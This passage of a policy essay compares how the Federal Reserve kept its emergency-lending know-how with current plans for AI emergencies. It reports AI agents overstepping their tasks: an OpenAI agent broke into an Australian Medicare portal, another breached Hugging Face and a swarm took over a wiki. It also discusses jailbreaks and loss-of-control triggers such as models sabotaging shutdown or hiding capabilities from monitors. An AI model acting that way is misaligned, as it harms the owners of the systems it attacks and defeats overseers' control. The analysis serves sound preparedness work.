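| Michael Held | Corporate secretary, New York Fed | General counsel, New York Fed | Left in June 2022 |
| Lorie Logan | Markets staff, New York Fed | Manager of the Fed's market operations | President of the Dallas Fed from August 2022 |
| Simon Potter | Economist, New York Fed | Had left in 2019 | Private sector |
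| Daleep Singh | Trader, Goldman Sachs | Head of the Markets Group, New York Fed | Left in February 2021 |

Van Der Weide may have been the most useful veteran for the money fund facility. Parkinson recalled that in September 2008 the two of them went to see Donald Kohn, the Board's vice chair, who told them the governors had some ideas for stopping the run. They told him none would work, because the funds either would not borrow from the Fed or had no legal authority to. The two men came back with a plan to lend to banks instead, which Parkinson compared to a Rube Goldberg machine, a comically complicated device.

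Van Der Weide helped draft the Dodd-Frank Act in 2009 while on loan to the Treasury, then worked in bank supervision until the Board made him general counsel in 2017 (Lieber 2022, *Lessons Learned*). So when the Fed rebuilt the AMLF as the MMLF, its chief lawyer had helped design the original and write the law that the new version had to satisfy. The AMLF's terms do not list the ideas officials had rejected, and a newcomer might well have proposed them again. However, Parkinson was speaking 15 years after the event, and Van Der Weide's influence on the MMLF is an inference from his job.

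Rosengren had worked at the Boston Fed since 1985 and had been its president since 2007 (Kelly 2023, in *Lessons Learned*). According to a Boston Fed biography, he led the bank through the creation of both the AMLF and the MMLF. He had also studied the AMLF's effects with Parkinson and three other economists. Few people knew the facility better, yet on 15 March 2020 he doubted that the Fed should do much for prime funds.

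Salzburg Global's *Charles Gray* describes another veteran, a lawyer who joined the Board in the middle of the crisis, in mid-March 2020, and drew on his work at the New York Fed from 2006 to 2016.

Many of the people involved in 2008 had also left by March 2020. Lieber reports that Kieran Fallon, who helped design the first CPFF, left the Board's legal division in 2011. Scott Alvarez, the general counsel in 2008, was retiring after nearly 36 years at the Board when it named Van Der Weide to succeed him (Federal Reserve Board, 2017). William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's Markets Group during the 2008 crisis and later the whole bank, left in 2018. Patricia Mosser, who had overseen many of the 2008 facilities there, had moved to Columbia University.

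The CPFF is therefore the best evidence that documents mattered. The Fed copied its terms almost word for word nine years after one of its designers had left. But some veterans remained, including Held and Logan, so the Fed did not have to rely on documents alone.

### What experience added

Documents help only people who know they exist. Ben Bernanke asked for the Fed's crisis handbook soon after he became chair in 2006, and staff gave him about four typed pages with instructions to open the discount window. In *Lessons from times before the FED*, the columnist David Warsh quotes Bernanke as saying that Timothy Geithner had a similar experience at the New York Fed. Yet that bank's lawyers had a binder of draft contracts called the Doomsday Book, and Geithner later credited it with the idea for the Bear Stearns loan. Policymakers may not have thought of the binder as a handbook, or the lawyers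 may not have shown it to them until they needed it.

Experience also helps people make decisions with too little information. Early in the 2008 crisis, Lehnert joined a weekend call with the regulator of a company that was asking the Fed for emergency support. The regulator kept asking him how much he would lend against the company's subprime mortgages and related securities. Nothing in his career had prepared him for the question, and he remembered answering something like "I don't know, not much." By March 2020, he was the official who briefed the Committee on the policy questions raised by a new commercial paper facility.

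Karen Dynan, another economist who had been at the Board in 2008, told the same conference that staff then had understood the substance but were not ready for the stress. Simon Potter told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that it was important to have people who had been through chaos before, and named Terry Checki, a New York Fed official who had worked on many emerging-market crises. Potter thought economists with that background had generally done better in 2008 than those who knew only the United States.

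By that standard Singh was less of a newcomer than he looks. He had never worked at the Fed, but at the Treasury he had dealt with Greece's near exit from the euro, the first sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, and Puerto Rico's debt crisis. He then worked for an asset manager. He had also kept in touch with some of the same people in pension funds, banks and hedge funds for almost 20 years, and knew what they usually told him. When they all began to report the same unusual thing, he took it seriously.

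The skill of judging what callers say is hard to write down. Kohn warned that in a crisis everyone who calls the Fed wants something from it, so officials have to work out whom to believe. In 2008 he could check a bank's story with the Fed's own supervisors. An official without such colleagues, or without Singh's sense of what his contacts normally say, would have more trouble telling a real emergency from a request for help.

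Held had a different kind of experience, having helped after 2008 to gather the records that the Fed had to give to Congress and to the inspector general for the bank rescue programme. He told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that in 2020 the Fed disclosed information unless it had a compelling reason to withhold it, whereas in 2008 it had at first needed a compelling reason to disclose anything. A written rule could have required this change, and the Dodd-Frank Act partly did, but Held said the Fed went further than the law required.

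These accounts come from experienced people explaining why experience matters, so they deserve some scepticism. The veterans also look less impressive in the public record of 2020. Nine days into a run on money funds, Lehnert did not think it had begun. Singh, who had no part in the 2008 facilities, was among the first to ask how to restart them. The evidence suggests that, at least for officials who had to decide what to do, experience of some crisis mattered more than experience with these particular facilities. The opposite may be true for the staff who had to write contracts and move cash.

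### No small group of heroes

Singh told the Yale Program on Financial Stability that managers avoided creating a small group of "crisis-fighting heroes" who carried all the instructions in their heads. The managers wrote down the procedures for running and overseeing each facility. They also rotated staff off the facilities so that the first wave could rest and others could learn the work.

Staff trained each other and moved between facilities, with the aim that almost anyone could help on any of them. Some came from other Reserve Banks and could bring what they learned back to those banks. The New York Fed also invited internal and external audits, which would have left another written record.

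People work more slowly while teaching a newcomer, which is a drawback in the middle of an emergency. The approach probably made more sense from late spring, when markets were calmer and the facilities were still open. Singh did not say how many people the Fed trained, and he left in February 2021, so his account is better evidence of what managers intended than of what the Fed retained.

The Board had tried something similar since 2010. It deliberately understaffed the new office that became its Division of Financial Stability, so that the office would have to borrow people from elsewhere. Lehnert said that one of the first five employees was a chief of staff whose job was to tell other divisions what was going on. Parkinson remembered that economists once tended to spend their whole careers in one section.

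The Yale interviews show why the Fed needed written procedures. Singh spoke in November 2022, less than two years after leaving. Asked why some facilities had received CARES Act money and others had not, he replied, "I used to remember this stuff." He also recalled that Boston's facilities had opened a little after New York's, but Boston's MMLF had opened three weeks before New York's CPFF. Held had forgotten that the MMLF had a guarantee instead of equity until he reviewed the facilities for his interview.

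Plans that the Fed never used are even easier to lose, because the only record of them is whatever its staff wrote down at the time. A facility that was used also leaves published terms, audits and transaction records. Singh described a long list of ideas for a worse crisis, including letting the MMLF accept second-tier commercial paper, which he said would have been new and complex, and buying assets from bond mutual funds.

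Papers can help someone who already knows the subject. After 2008 Jamie McAndrews, a research director at the New York Fed, organised a series of staff studies of the facilities and the thinking behind them. Potter, who had left the Fed by then, reread them in March and April 2020 to work out what his former colleagues would do next. He also recommended a chapter on the 2008 programmes that Logan had written with Parkinson and William Nelson. Potter had spent more than 20 years at the New York Fed, so he knew which papers to look for and how to read them.

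### Evidence from surgery and aircraft

Nobody has run an experiment on emergency lending in which some staff had old documents and others didn't, but surgical researchers have run a similar one. Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest and severe bleeding. Each team used checklists of the key steps in a randomly assigned half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest.

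The teams missed 23 per cent of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6 per cent when using the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists.

All the participants were trained professionals, so this is evidence that documents help experienced people, not that documents can replace them. It probably applies best to the routine parts of running a facility, such as checking an issuer's registration, applying a haircut or sending cash to the right account. A tired team doing these tasks for the first time in ten years could easily skip a step.

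The trial is much weaker evidence about the decisions in Washington. Fed officials had days rather than minutes, so they could check their memories against the files. The researchers had also chosen emergencies that the checklists covered, whereas the Fed first had to recognise the run on money funds and then decide whether a 2008 design suited a pandemic. Even for surgery, the trial measured only the steps teams missed in a simulation, not whether patients survived.

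The best-known estimate of how quickly an organisation forgets comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), which studied the labour hours Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. The hours fell as workers gained experience, but rose again after Lockheed cut production in the 1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4 per cent of its production experience each month, so without further production only about 61 per cent would remain after a year.

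Suppose a factory has the experience of building 100 planes and then stops production. At Benkard's rate, it has 61 planes' worth of experience left after one year and less than one plane's worth after ten. The last of the three 2008 facilities closed about ten years before the Fed announced the new ones.

Lockheed presumably still had its drawings when its workers became slower, so the estimate largely measures knowledge that the drawings did not contain. But building an airliner involves a huge number of hands-on tasks that workers get faster at through repetition, while much of the work on a lending facility is legal drafting and policy design, which people can do again from a good file. Central bank staff may also stay longer than factory workers do when production falls. The estimate therefore does not show that the Fed had lost 99 per cent of its knowledge by 2020.

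The slower openings in 2020 fit a milder version of the idea, that the Fed had kept the facility designs but lost some of its practice in using them. Remote work and competing tasks could also explain the slower openings.

### Practising in quiet times

Practice is the obvious way to keep skills from fading. Potter said the New York Fed had done a lot of work on operational readiness but should have done more. He thought a central bank should ideally be ready to lend on the day it announces a facility, and cited the CPFF as one that took too long.

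He also explained why managers practise too little. The person running an operation takes the blame if it fails. The people who decide whether to allow a rehearsal are less visible, so they have less reason to accept the burden of one. Practice also doesn't guarantee success. Staff had rehearsed repo operations while Potter was there, but something still went wrong when the New York Fed tried to run one on 17 September 2019, after he had left.

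The Fed can test its ordinary tools with real money. In early 2013, Logan proposed a new way of controlling interest rates, in which money funds and others would lend cash to the Fed overnight at a fixed rate. Staff tested it throughout 2014. In one test they cut the rate from 5 basis points to 3, then raised it to 7 and 10, and market rates rose by about the same amount. By the time the Fed first raised interest rates in December 2015, it had good evidence that the tool would work.

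The Fed could hardly test the Commercial Paper Funding Facility with real loans, because Section 13(3) allows such lending only in unusual and exigent circumstances. Staff could still rehearse with invented companies and no money. Lehnert said in 2023 that the Board had begun crisis simulations after 2020 to build "that crisis-management muscle" before people lost it. He thought the simulations were about as good as anything short of a real emergency, but that it was very hard to recreate the pressure of pricing a doubtful portfolio.

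### Does the knowledge survive in 2026?

Some emergency tools are now permanent. In July 2021 the Federal Open Market Committee set up one standing repo facility for dealers and banks and another for foreign central banks. Logan (2021) explained in *Liquidity Shocks* that they were made permanent because, when firms need cash immediately, even a nearly ready response can take long enough to make things worse. A standing facility also gives staff a reason to maintain its systems and procedures.

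But these facilities lend only against government and agency securities. Parkinson called the domestic one "very narrow". Running them gives no one practice in buying commercial paper or in lending to banks so they can buy assets from money funds. The Fed has done neither since the CPFF and MMLF closed in March 2021.

The Fed used Section 13(3) again in March 2023. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, it announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year against government securities. By the following Wednesday it had lent $11.9 billion. Held, Rosengren and Singh had left the Fed by then and Logan had moved to Dallas, so the Fed could still act quickly without them. But this was a fairly easy test, because banks already had accounts at the Reserve Banks and the collateral was simple to value.

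The same crisis showed that borrowers need practice too. Parkinson said that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which also failed that month, had not been properly prepared to borrow at the discount window. Companies that registered for the CPFF in 2020 may be no better prepared now, because their treasurers also change jobs.

The Federal Reserve Board's *Legal Division* (2026) lists Van Der Weide as still general counsel on 22 March 2026. It also lists two vacant posts: chief of staff, which Gray once held, and one associate general counsel. A great deal of knowledge about emergency lending law now seems to rest with one person, Van Der Weide, who joined the Board in 1998, though two vacancies don't indicate a crisis.

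In a May 2025 memo, Jerome Powell told staff that the Fed would cut its workforce by about 10 per cent over the next couple of years. The Board offered deferred resignation to employees who would be fully eligible to retire by the end of 2027. That group probably includes many who worked through the 2008 crisis, so the Fed could lose more than 10 per cent of its crisis experience.

The Washington Post's *Waller’s push to shake up Fed stirs fears over regional autonomy* (2026) reported in June on a separate plan to streamline the Fed's operations, which critics inside the Fed feared would weaken the 12 Reserve Banks. The Boston Fed ran both money fund facilities, so if the plan moves work between banks, someone will have to keep the records and the people who understand them together.

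The leadership has more crisis experience than the staffing changes might suggest. The new chair, Kevin Warsh (Federal Reserve Board, *Kevin Warsh, Chairman*), was a governor in 2008. Parkinson remembered that he and Warsh were the two people from the Board at the New York Fed on the weekend Lehman collapsed. Powell, who led the 2020 response, has stayed on as a governor. The reporter Claire Williams warned in *Who really controls the Fed board?* (2026) that his staying could lead to a power struggle, which could matter in an emergency because using Section 13(3) normally requires five votes.

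The PDCF is probably the easiest of the three to reopen, because the New York Fed still deals with primary dealers and lends to them through repo. The Fed's ability to run the CPFF is the most likely to have declined. That facility needs outside managers, a special purpose vehicle, Treasury money and a way to register hundreds of companies, and probably few staff have done any of that work since 2021. The Fed has the 2020 procedures on file, but it does not seem to have published a test of whether its current staff could use them.

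## What prepared plans exist for an AI emergency?

In March 2020 the Fed could start from term sheets that already set out who would lend, to whom and at what price. Governments and AI companies have written a lot about AI emergencies since 2024, but most of it concerns reporting. A reporting duty specifies who must tell an authority about a problem and how soon, while a plan to act also specifies who will deal with the problem and what power they have to do it. An AI company could meet every reporting deadline described below without anyone who receives the report having decided what to do next.

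### What Washington has written down

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and public bodies defend their computers, published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. It covers attacks on AI systems and flaws in them. CISA encourages companies that find either to send it the technical details. It offers to analyse them, warn others who may be at risk and coordinate the response. Companies share voluntarily and have no deadline, and the playbook gives CISA no new power to make anyone switch a system off.

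CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises in which the agency talked through an imagined incident with companies, federal agencies and foreign participants. The first took four hours and simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA held both exercises to gather material for the playbook, so they did not test the finished version.

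CISA, which writes plans for others, admitted in July 2026 that it had "missed" a chance to prepare for a security incident and had to write its own response plan during the incident, according to a news report reposted in *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook* (kamal, 2026).

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to work with industry so that incident response teams would have standards, methods and equipment suited to AI. The wording quoted by ANSI (2025) mentions "fly-away kits", the portable gear that a team takes to the site of an incident. The plan also asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. R Street's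 *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* explains that security chiefs would then have to coordinate with their agency's chief AI officer, its privacy officials and CAISI.

It is hard to tell what became of either request. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 recommendations against the public record in late August 2026. It found that the government had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and was working on nine, but it could not verify the other 33. The audit describes CAISI's published evaluations of AI models but does not discuss incident response, so the two requests may be among the 33. When ExecutiveGov reported on a related project, the government was still planning it. That project is a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats.

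The newest federal plan is a secret, voluntary framework under which the government reviews the most advanced AI models. It resulted from an executive order on AI oversight that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he had postponed a ceremony over doubts about a similar policy (O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). In September a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to these models.

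The framework may well include steps for a model that turns out to be dangerous, but outsiders can't check. The New York Fed also kept its Doomsday Book secret, but the lawyers who needed it had copies. An AI emergency would probably involve hospitals, power companies and foreign governments, which can't prepare for their part in a plan they have never seen.

### A binding power, used in June

The US government has acted quickly against an AI danger at least once, using a law written for other purposes. The Wilson Center reports that in June 2026 the administration placed a temporary export control on an Anthropic model after the company's partners flagged ways to get around its safeguards. The control limited access for non-US persons.

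Export controls normally keep weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign rivals. They only partly suited this case, because a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) works just as well for an American user. The administration seems to have chosen a power it already had and could use immediately. The Fed did something similar in 2008 when it stretched a Depression-era law to cover commercial paper. The public record does not show whether officials had drafted the control beforehand, or who could lift it.

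### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

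The accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump told reporters it was morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord had no dates at first. A White House task force, which had formally adopted its charter in October (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*), agreed on some dates with the companies on 3 December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of that month. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no set date for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

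The four layers are for finding problems inside a company. Suppose an auditor discovers that a model has broken into a hospital's network. The auditor would tell the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the fault, but the layers, as Mascellino describes them, don't include notifying the hospital.

### Duties to report

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance sets deadlines for a first report: two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or the environment.

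The Act also lets the European Commission, which the AI Office belongs to, act on a report by requiring a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It has held these powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026. They are the closest thing to standing emergency authority over AI models in any of the laws described here. But they don't come with a plan, so officials would have to work out during an emergency how to recall a model that thousands of businesses use every day.

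California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

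California defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a government website without injuring anyone would probably not qualify.

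The state laws may not last in their present form. According to the Wilson Center, a December 2025 executive order set up a process for identifying state AI policies to challenge, and in January 2026 the Justice Department created a task force to fight such laws in court. Congress passed a general cyberattack-reporting law in 2022 that would give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report, but its final rules had not yet taken effect and the administration had delayed them until May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov.

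### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Their safety frameworks are supposed to put these promises into practice.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework is one of the more specific plans. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI rates the model "High" and may release it only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A more dangerous model, rated "Critical", needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified those safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI has used this procedure, for example in July 2025,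 when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says the company "aims" to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

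The companies have fairly clear triggers for delaying a release. Like a term sheet, these settle a decision before anyone is under pressure. They help much less once the danger is outside the company, such as when thieves have already copied a model's weights. The promises are also mostly voluntary, and companies can rewrite them. California changes this a little by requiring large developers to publish how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow what they publish.

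### What researchers have proposed

Several research groups have tried to fill the gap in government planning. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, assessed how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign state that steals a model's weights, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) focused on the first of these and recommended that developers and governments decide in advance what counts as a warning sign, whom to alert and how to contain the system.

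Another RAND paper shows why containment has to start early. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, examines three ways governments could respond to a hostile AI that had already spread around the world: detonating a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to damage electronics, shutting down the internet, or releasing specialised software to fight the AI. Vermeer found that none of these could be relied on and that the first two would do great harm themselves.

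These proposals are not binding, and they are far from being documents an official could sign. The table compares the plans and duties that governments and companies have adopted.

| Document | Who acts | Trigger | Legal force | Time limit | Used or rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA playbook | Companies and CISA | Attack on an AI system, or a flaw in one | Voluntary | None | Two exercises held to prepare it |
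| Action Plan requests | NIST, CAISI and CISA | None, since they are instructions to prepare | Government policy | None | No public evidence |
| June 2026 framework | Federal reviewers and developers | Confidential | Voluntary | Confidential | Confidential |
| White House accord | Six companies | Problem found by monitoring or audit | Voluntary | January 2027 for setting up, none for fixing problems | Not yet fully in place |
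| EU AI Act and code | Developers report, Commission can restrict a model | Serious incident | Binding, though signing the code is optional | 2 to 15 days to report | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California law | Developers report | Critical safety incident | Binding | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York law | Developers report | Safety incident | Binding | 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |
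| Company frameworks | Company leadership | Model crosses a capability threshold | Mostly voluntary | Before release, or during development | Used for release decisions |

### Ninety-two days to the prime minister's office

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server and retrieved both public and non-public files.

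Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and texts the government released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post drawing on the Guardian's reporting, adds the date the agency first contacted OpenAI.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
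| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
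| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

Services Australia mostly followed existing procedure. OpenAI had written to an inbox where the public can report security flaws, which staff checked once a day. They triaged the message, brought in the agency's penetration testers (staff who look for weaknesses by attacking systems), and fixed and hardened the system while they investigated. On 15 September they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency.

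This procedure was designed for ordinary bug reports, such as a hobbyist might send in, but the email reported that a system belonging to one of the world's largest AI companies had already broken in. Nothing in the procedure seems to have marked the email as urgent enough for ministers. Services Australia also took 12 days to contact OpenAI, although the company had offered a briefing in its first message.

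OpenAI had less guidance to follow, and appears to have had no settled procedure for telling a foreign government what its agent had done. It found the breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs, which it began after another of its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then waited about a month to tell Australia so that it could finish investigating. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), describes the breach as a new kind of cyber incident and offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such behaviour.

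The Australian government improvised the political response. It set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies, and staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). By then, officials were also investigating whether the agent had compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

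A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of recording the incident, the email would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days sooner. A 15-day limit would have saved 14 days, and constant monitoring of the inbox would have saved a day and a half. None of these measures would have shortened the first 54 days, when apparently nobody knew about the breach. The duties in California and New York would not have helped Services Australia directly, because they require reports to American authorities, not to the owner of the attacked system.

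Detection can be much faster if the victim is monitoring its systems. Hugging Face found the July break-in itself, with help from its own AI, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI learned that the agent was its own only after investigating, according to Scientific American. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in on 24 July. The Medicare portal had been breached five weeks earlier, but the directorate did not hear about that breach until seven weeks after the notice.

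OpenAI has not always disclosed incidents voluntarily. It did not confirm that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it, and Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The Medicare breach did little known harm, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But a company that can choose when to tell the victim may take just as long when the harm is serious.

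### PHP's leaked fixes

In the second case, researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit the security of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. They found two critical flaws and reported them. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

For decades, software developers have followed a set procedure when someone finds a flaw. The finder tells the developers privately, the developers write a fix, and everyone keeps quiet until it is ready. The procedure needs no new law or government decision, and people who have never met can follow it because they all know the steps. In these respects it is a better template than anything in the table above.

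The usual procedure depends on secrecy, but word of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). These restrictions were probably improvised, because the procedure covers how to release a fix and leaves each website to decide how to protect itself in the meantime.

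By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. The quick fixes and the restrictions may have prevented it. The attackers may also have been slower than people feared. If so, the same response could fail against faster attackers.

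## What would the AI equivalent of a ready-made facility be?

To open a facility in 2020, the Fed needed a finding that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", a term sheet, a legal basis, outside contractors and people who knew the work. The AI equivalent, an emergency order, would need a counterpart to each, although it would have to stop something rather than get money moving again.

The nearest thing to a draft is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order a company to restrict or shut down an AI model. California is considering a similar power. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked a state agency for advice on a "kill switch" for the most advanced models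 and on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The agency has since recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

| Part of a Fed facility | AI counterpart | Where the AI version comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "Unusual and exigent" finding | A list of events that allow emergency action | AI Kill Switch Act |
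| Term sheet | A short draft order to restrict a model, secure its weights and warn defenders | Partly the AI Kill Switch Act, partly analogy with the Fed |
| Legal opinion | Written advice on which power supports each kind of order | Analogy with the Fed |
| Contracts with PIMCO and State Street | Standing agreements with outside evaluators and cloud providers | California's order for evaluators, analogy for cloud providers |
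| Veterans of 2008 | A trained roster whose members rotate | Analogy with the Fed |

### The trigger

Section 13(3) lets the Fed's governors judge whether circumstances are "unusual and exigent". The AI Kill Switch Act instead lists the events that would allow the Secretary to act. The Secretary could act if a model sabotaged a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system. Unintended behaviour that killed at least 10 people or did $100 million of damage would also count. Loss of control would count too, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

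Listing the triggers in advance settles the argument over when to start an emergency response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that there were no clear thresholds for when such an incident should start one. Some newer proposals still have this gap. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, notes that neither California's "emergency" nor the "serious and immediate danger" in a federal outline comes with a description of the evidence required.

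But a precise list can exclude the case that matters. The bill leaves out anything that happens during red-teaming "or other structured testing". Yet Lieu (2026, *AI is already too powerful*) argues for the bill by describing the Hugging Face break-in, which began when OpenAI gave a model a cybersecurity test. OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was structured testing, and the government could have replied that a test ends when the model leaves its controlled environment. The government might well have won, but the argument would have taken place while the agent was loose. A drafter could avoid this by adding a general clause for unlisted dangers and requiring more officials to approve its use.

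### The order

Officials seem to have improvised the export control of June 2026. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave no details of the security concern. To be sure of complying, the company cut off all customers, American or not. Fortune (2026) reported that it did so late that evening, so the order took effect within about seven hours.

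The order's main weakness was therefore its breadth rather than slow execution, though the public record doesn't show how long officials had worked on it beforehand. It affected far more people than it needed to. Lieu complains that the government had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". A draft already on file might not have saved much time that evening, but it could have given officials something narrower to sign.

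Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the operations that depend on it to an earlier version or a backup. After an order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then check compliance by audit or inspection.

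The order itself could fit on one page, like a term sheet. Suppose an agent that manages computer networks has begun creating hidden accounts. A draft order for this case might tell the developer to:

- disable the agent's ability to create accounts within two hours, and suspend the agent if that fails
- keep a sealed copy of the weights and limit access to named staff
- send CISA and any affected organisation the technical signs of a break-in within four hours
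- keep these measures in place for 72 hours, unless officials renew the order.

The last two items go beyond the bill, which would require notice to a model's users and operators but not to other organisations the model may have attacked, and which sets no end date for an order. The Fed's term sheets always included an end date. An AI order also needs conditions for restarting the model. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that officials must remove the threat before they relax containment, because a hostile system may have left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

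Officials would need a small set of draft orders that share the same legal wording but differ in the technical steps, because those steps depend on the incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that blocking an account or an internet address can stop a criminal who is misusing a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped unnoticed may require several broader measures at once.

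### Authority, contracts and people

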